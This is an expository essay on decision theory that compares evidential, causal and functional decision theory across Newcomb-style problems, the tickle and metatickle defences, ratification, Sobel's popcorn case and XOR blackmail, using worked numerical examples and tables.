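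Yudkowsky designed another case, Newcomb's Soda, so that the agent cannot know her own desires before she chooses. In a double-blind trial, a pseudo-random algorithm gives half of the subjects a chocolate soda and half a vanilla soda. The chocolate soda produces a strong subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda produces one for vanilla. A subject can detect her desire only by seeing which ice cream she picks. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000 after the trial, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

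An evidentialist values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Followers of CDT and FDT keep the chance of having drunk the chocolate soda at one half, so they value chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000, and eat vanilla. Yudkowsky put this problem and Newcomb's to four friends who knew neither. All four chose vanilla, and three would also take one box. He grants that the sample is small, but it is some evidence that the combination FDT recommends comes naturally to people.

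Whether the evidentialist is right to eat chocolate depends on what the earlier subjects knew, which Yudkowsky's description doesn't make clear. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* points out that the agent is herself a subject in the trial and has no reason to think that the others were told less than she was. On that assumption, the essay endorses eating chocolate. Yudkowsky finds the 90% figure believable because people are so good at rationalising the answer they already prefer, which suggests that he too pictured subjects who thought about their choice.

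A commenter on the essay objects that the reported figures could not come from a trial full of decision theorists. If many subjects had adopted CDT or EDT before they drank anything, they would have chosen the same flavour whichever soda they got, and there would be little correlation to report. To make the objection exact for subjects who had settled on vanilla, suppose a fraction *f* of subjects eat vanilla regardless, and all the rest eat the flavour their soda makes them want. The proportion of vanilla-eaters who drank the vanilla soda is then 1 / (1 + *f*), which is 90% only if *f* is one ninth. If the soda had a weaker effect on the rest, *f* would have to be even smaller.

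A subject who is sure she belongs to the minority who had made up their minds beforehand has a 50% chance of having drunk the chocolate soda, so she should eat vanilla even by the evidentialist's calculation. The essay's reply is that the soda might influence which decision theory a subject finds convincing, in which case her confidence that she had already made up her mind would count for much less.

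Yudkowsky also asks what an evidentialist would do if she could bind herself to a flavour before drinking. She would bind herself to vanilla, because a decision made before the algorithm assigns the sodas is no evidence about which one she will get. If she waited, she would choose chocolate. He regards this as inconsistent, since the timing of the choice does not affect her payoff.

The essay replies that the answer again depends on the earlier subjects. If they too had bound themselves in advance, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had still drunk the vanilla soda, then binding herself to vanilla would be bad news as well. This reply is hard to accept, because if the assignment really is random and comes after the subjects have bound themselves, such a record could only be a fluke and would give her no reason to expect the pattern to continue.

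The last variant is the *toxoplasmosis dilemma*. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes infected rats less averse to the smell of cats, which helps it return to cats when they eat the rats. For a while after 2011, some researchers thought that it also made infected people fonder of cats. According to the Alignment Forum's page on the dilemma, these findings may not have held up, but the dilemma assumes that they did. In an experiment, 20% of the subjects who chose to pet a kitten had a latent infection, compared with 10% of those who declined. The kitten in front of the agent cannot infect her. Petting it gains her 1,000 units of pleasure, and having the infection loses her 10,000,000.

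The link between act and infection is far weaker than in the smoking lesion, but an evidentialist still declines by a wide margin. Petting has an expected utility of 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000,000 = −1,999,000, and declining has −1,000,000. The page also considers an evidentialist who notices that everyone who reasons as she does declines. Among such people, declining is not evidence about infection, so she should expect to be infected at the average rate for all subjects instead of the lower rate among those who declined. If half of the subjects pet the kitten, that average is 15%. Petting it would still be evidence of a higher risk, and an increase of more than 0.01 percentage points over the average outweighs the pleasure, so she still declines. But the records contain no one who reasoned as she does and then petted the kitten, so she has to estimate the size of that increase from other people's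 behaviour.

Followers of FDT pet the kitten. To judge how worried they should be afterwards, the page suggests looking at a control group whose members meet a safe kitten without hearing about toxoplasmosis. Hearing about the parasite doesn't change an ideal follower's choice, so if she pets the kitten, she should consider herself about as likely to be infected as the people in the control group who petted theirs.

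The page then raises a difficulty that the black box in Yudkowsky and Soares's diagram was meant to avoid. If the parasite works by making people enjoy kittens more, an agent who sees herself pet one learns something about her own utility function. But FDT defines her decision procedure partly in terms of that function, so an ideal follower of FDT should already know it. Real people lack this self-knowledge, and according to the page, no one has yet worked out how FDT and its close relatives should represent an agent who is unsure what she wants.

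## Replies from self-knowledge: tickles, metatickles and ratification

Evidentialists defend their theory by pointing out that most people know something about what they want. If a woman already knows from her craving for a cigarette that she probably has the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence of it, so evidential decision theory can allow her to smoke for pleasure. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, in which the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money.

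### How a desire screens off the act

The argument relies on screening off, which also figures in the evidentialist's reply about reference classes. In symbols, a fact T screens off an act A from a state S if P(S | A & T) = P(S | T). Khan lets T describe all of the agent's beliefs and desires, lets C stand for the common cause (here, the lesion), and reasons in three steps:

1. The lesion affects the act only through beliefs and desires. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, carriers are therefore no more likely to smoke than anyone else: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
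2. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions. Among these people, then, smokers are no more likely than non-smokers to carry the lesion.
3. Smoking is linked to cancer only through the lesion, so among these people smoking is no sign of cancer.

An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires assigns the same probability to cancer whether or not she smokes. Smoking then has the higher expected utility, by the amount she values the pleasure.

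Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains the same point with a causal diagram. One path runs from the lesion through the desire to smoking, and another from the lesion to cancer. Smoking is evidence of cancer because an observer can reason back along the first path and forward along the second. Holding the desire fixed blocks that reasoning as effectively as holding the lesion fixed. Vassend concludes that sophisticated evidentialists imitate causal reasoning by conditioning on whatever confounds the act and the outcome, even if they don't describe it that way.

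Suppose that half of 1,000 people have the lesion. The desire to smoke occurs in 90% of those with the lesion and 10% of the rest. Of the people with the desire, 90% smoke, as do 10% of the people without it. Among the 500 carriers, 405 smoke with the desire and 5 without it. Among the other 500, 45 smoke with the desire and 45 without it. Of the 500 smokers, 410 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) is 0.82. Of the 500 who refrain, 90 have it, so P(lesion | refrain) is 0.18.

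Of the 500 people who have the desire, 450 smoke, including 405 carriers, and 50 refrain, including 45 carriers, so 90% of each group has the lesion. A woman who knows that she has the desire should therefore be 90% sure that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. With the payoffs of the standard case, smoking is worth $109,000 to her and refraining $108,000, so she smokes. Before she considered her desire, refraining had looked better by $626,200.

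This result is fragile. Suppose the lesion also influences smoking directly, so that among people with the desire, 91% of carriers smoke and 89% of the others do. P(lesion) is then about 0.902 if she smokes and 0.880 if she refrains. This makes refraining better by about $20,100, so the evidentialist gives up smoking again. Even rates of 90.06% and 89.94% would be enough to change her mind.

A small error in her knowledge of the desire has a similar effect. Suppose the lesion acts only through the desire, but her sense of whether she has the desire is wrong 1% of the time, and her smoking depends on the desire she really has. If she seems to feel the desire, refraining is some evidence that she does not have it. Her probability of having the lesion is then 0.899 if she smokes and 0.833 if she refrains.

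| What she knows | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she refrains | EDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her desire | 0.820 | 0.180 | Refrain, by $626,200 |
| That she has the desire | 0.900 | 0.900 | Smoke, by $1,000 |
| That she has the desire, but the lesion also acts directly | 0.902 | 0.880 | Refrain, by about $20,100 |
| That she seems to have the desire, with a 1% chance of error | 0.899 | 0.833 | Refrain, by about $63,500 |

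Smoking would be justified only if her error rate were below about 1 in 7,000. Few people know their own minds that well, though the figure depends on the very unequal stakes. If smoking were worth $100,000 to her, it would still be justified at an error rate of 1%.

### Whether the agent can know enough

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, suggested a version of the case in which the gene affects both people's desires and whether those who intend to smoke actually do so. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses this version as part of its treatment of Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try. Smoking would be evidence of the gene but trying to smoke would not, so EDT tells her to try. Schwarz accepts this answer.

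It's harder to explain away an influence that affects what she decides. Some of these influences are just finer details of her desires, such as their strength, and she could include those in what she knows about herself. Others might affect how she reasons. Eells and Ahmed both deny that the lesion could work by changing a person's decision rule, but Neal disagrees with them.

Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that the agent knows her desires. Ahmed suggests that she could not apply decision theory without knowing them. Schwarz replies that decision theory requires her only to choose the act with the highest expected utility given her beliefs and desires. Someone could do this reliably without being able to report any of those beliefs or desires. If she doesn't know her utilities, she may be unable to calculate the expected utility of each act, but the theory doesn't require her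 to.

Schwarz adds details to the smoking lesion to show how this could happen. In his version, a gene separately causes cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than neither smoke nor have cancer. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene, slightly prefers smoking, and strongly prefers to avoid cancer, but she doesn't know any of this by introspection. Since every carrier smokes, refraining would be excellent evidence that she lacks the gene. EDT therefore recommends that she refrain, although each kind of person in the story acts rationally by the evidentialist's own standard. Schwarz thinks the story may be coherent, though he is not fully convinced.

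Ahmed also suggests that an agent who doesn't know about her desire would discover it while deliberating. As she becomes confident that she will smoke, she can infer that she wants to. Schwarz objects that she gets this information at the wrong time. While she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, smoking is no longer news, but she has already made up her mind, and the expected utility of refraining is undefined.

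Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses a point of Stalnaker's to defend introspection against the objection that people have unconscious beliefs. If beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about those beliefs, and an agent might therefore take account of her desires without being able to put them into words. This makes self-knowledge more common than it seems, but the figures above also require it to be nearly perfect. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which applies these problems to artificial agents, lists two exceptions to the tickle defence: an agent that lacks a good enough model of itself, and an agent that thinks the statistics describe others who decide much as it does.

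Ahmed also remarks that if the agent can sense whether she has the tickle, she isn't in a real smoking lesion situation. Neal agrees, because such a case could not show whether EDT or CDT is correct. The remark helps the evidentialist by removing a counterexample, but it implies that the tickle defence doesn't help when the agent can't detect the tickle. Neal also suspects that the defence is not why nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke. They may be applying causal reasoning intuitively, and the talk of tickles may be an attempt to remove causation from that reasoning afterwards.

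### Eells's metatickle

The agent in Newcomb's problem may feel no tickle. Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, which he called a metatickle: a proposition about her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. If so, an agent who knows exactly what she believes and wants can learn nothing more about the common cause from her act.

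This argument applies to Newcomb's problem as well as to the lesion. Something about the agent must have allowed the predictor to foresee her choice. If it affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows what these are, then her knowledge screens off her choice from the contents of box B. EDT then assigns the same probability to box B being full whichever act she chooses, so it recommends taking both boxes. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this result because they thought taking both boxes was correct and wanted to show that an evidentialist could agree.

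Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without relying on a common cause. He argued in 1981 that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has when she finishes deliberating, which may differ from those she had at the start. Her choice is evidence about the world when she begins to deliberate, but by the end she nearly knows what she will do, so the act itself adds very little evidence.

Huttegger thinks that both of them treated deliberation too casually, because neither explained how the agent's final beliefs develop from her initial ones. Skyrms had supplied a model of this, in which an agent gives a probability to each act she might choose and adjusts it as she deliberates. If she becomes more confident that she will take one box, she has evidence that the predictor expected this, so she becomes more confident that box B is full. This changes the expected utilities of her acts, which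 changes what she expects to do, and so on.

Under Skyrms's rule, her probability of choosing an act rises while that act has the higher expected utility, and stops changing when the two acts have equal expected utility. To represent Eells's idea, he also assumed that the act gives her less evidence about the box as she becomes surer of what she will do.

Let *x* be her probability of taking both boxes, and let the gap be her probability that box B is full if she takes one box minus her probability that it is full if she takes both. With the usual payoffs, the expected payoff of taking one box exceeds that of taking both by $1,000,000 times the gap, minus $1,000. She therefore leans toward one box when the gap is above 0.001 and toward both boxes when it is below.

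For illustration, suppose the gap is 3.92 × *x* × (1 − *x*). The gap is then 0.98 when she is undecided, the same as with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and falls to zero as she becomes certain of either act. If she starts undecided, one box looks far better, so *x* falls. When *x* reaches about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001 and the acts look equally good. If *x* fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and *x* would rise again, so she stays there. She ends up more than 99.9% sure that she will take one box, though Skyrms wrote that she would be "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". On these figures, she would end up taking both boxes only if she started more than 99.97% sure of taking them.

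Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, which stops her from remaining undecided. Huttegger objects that a model that relies on her impatience is closer to a new decision theory than to EDT, which has no rule for how impatient an agent should be. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead her to take both boxes, since she might just as easily settle on one.

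### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for how the agent's leaning changes but replaces the assumption that the gap depends on how sure she is of what she will do. Huttegger thinks this assumption misrepresents Eells, whose idea was that correlations vanish as the agent learns about her own attitudes, even if she remains undecided. In Huttegger's model, the gap shrinks as long as she deliberates, whichever act she is leaning toward, and does not reopen once it has closed.

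Suppose each round of reflection halves the gap. At first it is 0.98, and she leans strongly toward one box. After ten rounds it is about 0.00096, below the 0.001 at which the two acts look equally good. From then on, taking both boxes looks better, and she moves steadily toward it until she is certain that she will take both, wherever she started.

In Skyrms's model, the deliberator stops when the acts look equally good. Huttegger asks why a careful deliberator would stop there, since her acts are still correlated with the box's contents and further thought might reveal something relevant. He also shows that this stopping point is fragile, because any further weakening of the correlation makes taking both boxes look better and restarts her deliberation.

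In the simplest version of Huttegger's model, the agent oddly ends up sure that she will take both boxes but gives box B an even chance of being full. He traces this to the simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. When he lets them vary separately, he can also assume that she becomes certain that box B is empty as she becomes certain of taking both boxes. She takes both boxes with or without this further assumption.

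The model works only if the gap shrinks far enough. Huttegger accepts that it may not, because the agent may think that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by reflecting. If her reflection stops when the gap is 0.01, taking one box is still better by $9,000, so she does that. He describes an agent as acting with *integrity* if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule that she considers correct. An agent whose gap doesn't close believes that something else also influences her choice, so she doesn't regard herself as acting with integrity. He concludes that EDT and CDT agree about Newcomb's problem when the agent acts with integrity and may disagree when she doesn't.

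This claim is weaker than one by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Huttegger also discusses. Ramsey held that, from the agent's own point of view, a present choice is never evidence about the past, although it may be evidence for other people or for her later self. If he was right, an evidentialist would always take both boxes. Huttegger requires this only of agents who act with integrity.

In 1981 Lewis had argued against the tickle defence that decision theory should not advise only fully rational agents, at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He accepted that an agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem. A partly rational agent might, either because something other than her beliefs and desires influences her or because she can't tell how strong they are. We can still ask which act would be rational for her.

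Huttegger replies that any decision theory makes demands that real people fail to meet. A causal decision theorist, for example, has to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the theories first and ask who can follow them later. This is fair if the aim is to compare ideals. But the smoking lesion was supposed to show that EDT gives bad advice to someone who doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and describing what she would do if she knew herself perfectly doesn't show that the advice was good. Eells himself wrote that it is desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents.

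Huttegger adds that a causal decision theorist who lacks integrity is also in an uncomfortable position. She still takes both boxes, because she uses the same probability for both acts, but she believes that her reasons don't fully determine what she does.

### Unstable problems

Khan applies Huttegger's model to Gibbard and Harper's story about Death, whose appointment book reliably lists where people will be. In this problem, each act looks worse as soon as the agent decides on it. In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she is where Death expects her to be. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 whether or not she survives.

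An evidentialist who hasn't deliberated about her own state of mind stays, because she expects to die wherever she goes and staying is cheaper. A causal decision theorist can't settle. If she is inclined to stay, Death is probably in Damascus and she would do better to flee, but if she is inclined to flee, he is probably in Aleppo and she would do better to stay. The philosopher James Joyce has a more sophisticated version of CDT in which she finishes deliberating with a fixed probability of fleeing. Khan puts this at 0.474. (If Death is right 99% of the time, the figure that makes the two acts equally good on the payoffs stated is about 0.449, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

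Let *s* be Tereza's probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and *f* her probability that he is in Aleppo if she flees. Staying is worth 10*s* and fleeing is worth 9 − 10*f*, so staying is better if *s* + *f* is more than 0.9 and fleeing is better if it is less. The evidentialist's choice here depends on the sum of two conditional probabilities, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on the difference between two.

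Deliberation in Huttegger's model makes the two probabilities equal but need not change their sum. Khan considers a version she finds plausible, in which the probabilities move toward each other by equal amounts. If Death is right 99% of the time, *s* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.99, and they meet at 0.5. Their sum remains 1, so Tereza stays. If Death were worse at predicting flight, so that *f* was 0.85, the sum would be 0.86 and she would flee. Either way she ends up certain of what she will do, whereas Joyce's causal decision theorist ends up divided.

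Khan proves that the same holds for a general class of unstable problems with two acts and two states. Khan also proves that in problems structured like Newcomb's, including the smoking lesion, any process that closes the gap leads to the causalist's answer. The two theories could still agree about Tereza's problem, but only if her probabilities changed unequally, at exactly the speeds needed to bring her to the causalist's figure. Khan considers this contrived and concludes that the metatickle approach has not yet reconciled the theories.

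Tereza's final beliefs are also strange. She is certain that she will stay and knows that Death is right 99% of the time, yet she thinks she has an even chance of survival. If she used her certainty as evidence about where Death will be, she would expect him in Damascus, and fleeing would look better again, which would put her in the causalist's predicament.

### Ratification

Jeffrey proposed revising EDT instead of defending it. He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it, since people sometimes fail to do what they have decided. An act is *ratifiable* if, assuming the agent has finally decided on it, performing it would be at least as good as performing any alternative. Jeffrey's advice was to choose ratifiable acts, or as he put it, to choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen.

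Suppose the agent in the smoking lesion case assumes that she has decided to smoke. On the figures above, her probability of having the lesion is then 0.82. If whatever might stop her from carrying out her decision is unrelated to the lesion, the probability stays at 0.82 whether or not she goes on to smoke. Smoking is then better by $1,000, so it is ratifiable. If she assumes that she has decided to refrain, the probability is 0.18 whichever act she performs, and smoking is again better by $1,000, so refraining is not ratifiable.

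The same reasoning leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If she assumes she has decided on one box, she is 99% sure that box B is full. Taking only box B is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she assumes she has decided on both, taking only box B is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so that decision is ratifiable.

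Jeffrey gave up this proposal within two years. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, reports that a version of the prisoner's dilemma suggested by van Fraassen changed Jeffrey's mind. Each prisoner gets 4 years if both confess and 1 year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 10 years. Usually confessing is ratifiable, because a prisoner who assumes he has decided to confess expects the other to confess too, and would then expect 10 years instead of 4 if he stayed silent. In van Fraassen's version, anything that stopped a prisoner from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other as well. His silence would then be a sign of the other's silence, and he would expect 1 year instead of 4. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable and staying silent is, but Jeffrey still thought the prisoner should confess.

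Sobel finds this version implausible because the prisoner must imagine something, such as a stroke, that prevents him from carrying out his decision without changing his mind, and there is no reason why a stroke should affect both prisoners at once. Sobel offers his own example, directed at both Eells and Jeffrey.

A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He believes the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen when, and only when, there is popcorn to sell. The flash is too quick for him to notice consciously, but he is very suggestible, and he is nearly sure he will go for popcorn only if the signal has influenced him. So going would be strong evidence that there is popcorn, and staying strong evidence that there is none.

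Sobel's argument does not depend on exact figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the man values going and finding popcorn at 10, going and finding none at −10, staying when there is some at −1, and staying when there is none at 0. He puts the probability of popcorn at 0.02 overall, 0.95 if he goes and 0.01 if he stays. Going has an evidential expected utility of 9 and staying has about 0. Calculated with the overall probability, however, going is worth −9.6 and staying is still worth about 0, so a causal decision theorist stays in his seat.

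Eells's method makes matters worse. The man calculates that going is the better act, so he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the time his act gives him no further evidence, he is nearly certain of the popcorn whatever he does, and going is still the better act. CDT would also recommend going on those final beliefs. The error is in how he formed them, by inferring that there is popcorn from his own calculation that going is better.

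Ratification fails here as well. If he assumes he has decided to stay but finds himself going anyway, the best explanation is that the signal made him go. Going would then be evidence of popcorn and would look better than staying, so staying is not ratifiable. If he assumes he has decided to go, he is nearly sure there is popcorn. A mishap on the way would not change that, so going is ratifiable.

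In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the causalist's choice is better whatever the state of the world, so an evidentialist will make the same choice once her act gives her no evidence about that state. In the popcorn case, neither of the man's options is better in every state, so he needs the right probability for popcorn as well as an uninformative act. Sobel thinks that if philosophers had considered cases like this from the start, they would probably never have tried the tickle defence.

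### Using an intention as evidence

A method from computer science also treats what an agent is about to do as evidence of a hidden cause, but it then evaluates her options causally. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Which one a gambler is drawn to depends on whether she is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though she doesn't realise this. The casino knows it, and sets the machines to detect her condition and pay out less often on the one she is drawn to. That machine pays out 10% of the time if she is sober and 20% if she is drunk, while the other pays out 50% of the time if she is sober and 40% if she is drunk.

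Half of the gamblers are drunk, so gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. Inspectors who assign players at random find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Neither set of figures favors either machine. Bareinboim and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms did no better than guessing on this problem.

A gambler can do better by noticing which machine she is about to play and playing the other one, which wins 45% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues' regret decision criterion tells the agent to treat her inclination as an observation and choose the act that would have the best results for people with that inclination. In probabilistic terms, she conditions on her inclination and intervenes on her act.

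In the smoking lesion, the rule would have the agent note whether she was about to smoke, revise her probability of having the lesion, and then smoke if she would enjoy it. An intention is a better tickle than a desire in one respect. In the example where the lesion also acted directly, the desire didn't reveal all of the lesion's influence, but the intention does if all of that influence comes before she forms it. Her intention would still not reveal an influence that acts between the intention and the act, as in van Fraassen's version of the lesion. An evidentialist would have to worry about this, but someone who intervenes on the act would not.

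The casino also shows why an agent's knowledge of her inclinations is useful to a causal decision theorist. The agent can infer from her inclination which machine will pay, whereas in the smoking lesion it reveals her risk of cancer but makes no difference to what she should do. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this method to sequences of decisions and applies it to automated systems, which may perform worse if they disregard what a human was inclined to do.

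### Comparison with functional decision theory

The tickle defence and FDT both recommend smoking, but for different reasons. The tickle defence keeps the evidentialist's rule and credits the agent with enough extra evidence that her act is no longer evidence about the lesion. FDT changes the rule, so that even if smoking is strong evidence of the lesion, that is no reason against smoking. A follower of FDT therefore smokes in all four rows of the table above, and in Schwarz's version of the case, however little she knows about her desires.

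The follower of FDT must be very confident that her cancer doesn't depend on her procedure's output, just as the evidentialist must be very confident that she knows herself. Which kind of confidence is easier to get depends on the case. A medical researcher could give the follower of FDT good evidence that a lesion doesn't respond to people's reasoning, but it's hard to see who could assure the evidentialist that she isn't mistaken about her own desires.

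In Newcomb's problem, an evidentialist takes both boxes if the metatickle screens off her choice from the prediction, while a follower of FDT takes only box B. The follower of FDT may know just as much about her own deliberation, and may even have inferred from it that box B is probably full. But she doesn't hold that conclusion fixed when she evaluates taking both boxes, just as she doesn't hold the visible contents fixed when the boxes are transparent. Knowing more about herself gives her no reason to remove the arrow that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from her decision procedure to the prediction.

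Sobel's popcorn problem separates the theories further. The popcorn doesn't depend on the man's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT uses the probability of 0.02 and stays in his seat, as a causal decision theorist would. Sobel mentions that the same probabilities could arise if the manager were a reliable predictor who stocked popcorn only for customers who were going to buy it. In that version the popcorn does depend on the man's procedure, so a follower of FDT would go.

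The table shows the verdicts on six problems. The metatickle column assumes that deliberation closes the gap completely, and its last row also assumes that the agent's probabilities change by equal amounts.

| Problem | EDT | EDT with metatickle | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | refrains | smokes | smokes | smokes |
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
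| Twins' game | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Popcorn, signal on the screen | goes | goes | stays | stays |
| Popcorn, manager predicts | goes | goes | stays | goes |
| Death in Damascus, fleeing costs more | stays in Damascus | stays in Damascus | unsettled | stays in Damascus |

The evidentialist and the follower of FDT both stay in Damascus, but they disagree about how bad the situation is. If Death is right 99% of the time, the follower of FDT values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, because she expects to die in either city. Khan's deliberating evidentialist values staying at 5 and fleeing at 4.

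An evidentialist could still match FDT on both the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem if she knew her desires well enough to screen off the lesion but did not know her final choice well enough to screen off the predictor. These conditions are compatible, because she can notice a craving before she decides, whereas a good predictor may have foreseen her choice before she could. On the usual payoffs, the remaining difference between the probabilities conditional on each choice would have to be below about 0.001 for the lesion and above about 0.001 for the box. Whether both conditions held would depend on her psychology and the predictor's skill, so an evidentialist who smokes and takes one box might start taking both boxes after becoming slightly better at predicting her own choices.

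## Correlations that self-knowledge cannot remove

The tickle defence lets an evidentialist smoke if she knows her own desires. It would suit an artificial agent even better than a person, since a program would normally have access to its own utility function and would know whether it valued smoking before it chose. A counterexample to EDT that worked for such an agent would need a correlation that did not depend on its desires. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider what decision procedure a highly capable AI system should approximate, and describe two situations in which they think EDT would choose badly, one involving a cosmic ray and the other a blackmailer's message.

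### The cosmic ray

In the first situation, an agent is almost certain to choose a poor option and will choose the best one only if cosmic rays have damaged it. If it supposes that it has chosen the best option, it infers that it is damaged and that it would pay a large sum for a reset. That expense can make the best option look worse than the poor one.

Yudkowsky and Soares later added dollar amounts to the example. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, and if she learns that it has, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she is convinced that she would take the $1 without the ray, she regards taking the $100 as a sure sign of the ray and values that option at $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1.

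She is right that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, and she does lose $900 on those occasions. Unlike the evidentialist in the smoking lesion, she is also right about whom the statistics describe, but she still gives up $99 whenever no ray strikes. Followers of CDT and FDT take the $100, because their choice has no effect on whether a ray strikes. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that if someone warned these agents that they only ever take the $100 when struck, they would ignore the warning and prove it false.

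Whether the evidentialist makes this mistake depends heavily on what she expects of herself beforehand. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and she gives probability *h* to deciding on the $100. If *h* is also one in a million, then taking the $100 is equally likely to result from the ray or from her own decision. Taking it is then worth about −$400, so she takes the $1. If *h* is more than about nine in a million, the expected cost of the check-up is less than the extra $99, so she takes the $100. An agent who begins undecided therefore takes the $100. So does one who begins convinced that she will take it, since for her taking the $1 would be a sign of the ray.

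In this problem, an EDT agent can thus hold either of two self-confirming beliefs, and EDT gives her no reason to prefer the profitable one. If she holds the less profitable belief, knowing herself better doesn't help, because the surer she is that she will take the $1, the more strongly taking the $100 would indicate damage.

Realistic agents sometimes fail to do what they have concluded they should. *Is EDT correct?*, an online post sympathetic to evidential reasoning, proposes that such an agent should therefore treat her reasoning as choosing its own conclusion, not her final act. A cosmic ray is equally likely to strike whichever conclusion she reaches, so concluding that she should take the $100 is better by almost $99. Ahmed made the same move when he told van Fraassen's smoker to consider trying to smoke. This response fails, and the cosmic ray remains a serious problem, only if she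 gives no probability at all to reaching the better conclusion, because EDT then has nothing to condition on.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein's other case is more troublesome. Yudkowsky and Soares's simplified version is the blackmail problem about termites. They call it *XOR blackmail*, after "exclusive or", because the predictor asks the owner for $1,000 only if exactly one of two statements is true: her house has termites, or she will pay on reading the letter. The letter states this condition but not which statement is true. Termites would cost her $1,000,000, and so far she has heard only a rumour of them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume for simplicity that the predictor never makes a mistake.

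Termites have nothing to do with people's willingness to pay. Suppose there are 10,000 houses, 1% of them have termites, and half of the owners would pay on receiving such a letter, whatever the state of their houses:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 50 owners, no letter | 4,950 owners, letter |
| Would refuse | 50 owners, letter | 4,950 owners, no letter |

Before any letters go out, the chance of termites is 1% both for owners who would pay and for owners who would refuse. Among the 5,000 owners who receive a letter, all those who would refuse have termites and none of those who would pay do. Willingness to pay is therefore perfectly correlated with having no termites among these owners, although neither influences the other and they have no common cause.

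The correlation appears because the letter is a common effect of the two. Learning that a common effect has occurred can make its independent causes informative about each other. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely. The termite letter influences the owner's beliefs in the same way, and the predictor chose the condition for sending it to make that influence as strong as possible.

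An evidentialist who reads the letter expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

The comparison was different before the letter came. Each owner has a 1% chance of termites. If an owner's procedure is to pay, she gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 when the house has termites, and she gets the letter and loses $1,000 when it doesn't. Her expected loss is $10,000 + $990 = $10,990. If her procedure is to refuse, she loses $1,000,000 when the house has termites and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is $10,000. Paying adds $990 to the expected loss and does not make termites less likely.

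Soares and Fallenstein's original uses more extreme figures. An artificial investor sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code sends a message on the same kind of condition and asks for $100 million. An investor that follows EDT pays, because after reading the message it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. This policy has an expected loss of $100.2 million, against $0.6 million for refusing. The researcher can collect in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

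A follower of FDT refuses, because what her procedure returns affects the letter and not the termites. Her probability of termites stays at 1% whether she supposes that it returns "pay" or "refuse", and she compares the two expected losses of $10,990 and $10,000. (The calculation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives $11,000 for paying, because it charges the $1,000 even to an owner with termites, who would get no letter and so would have nothing to pay. The verdict is the same.)

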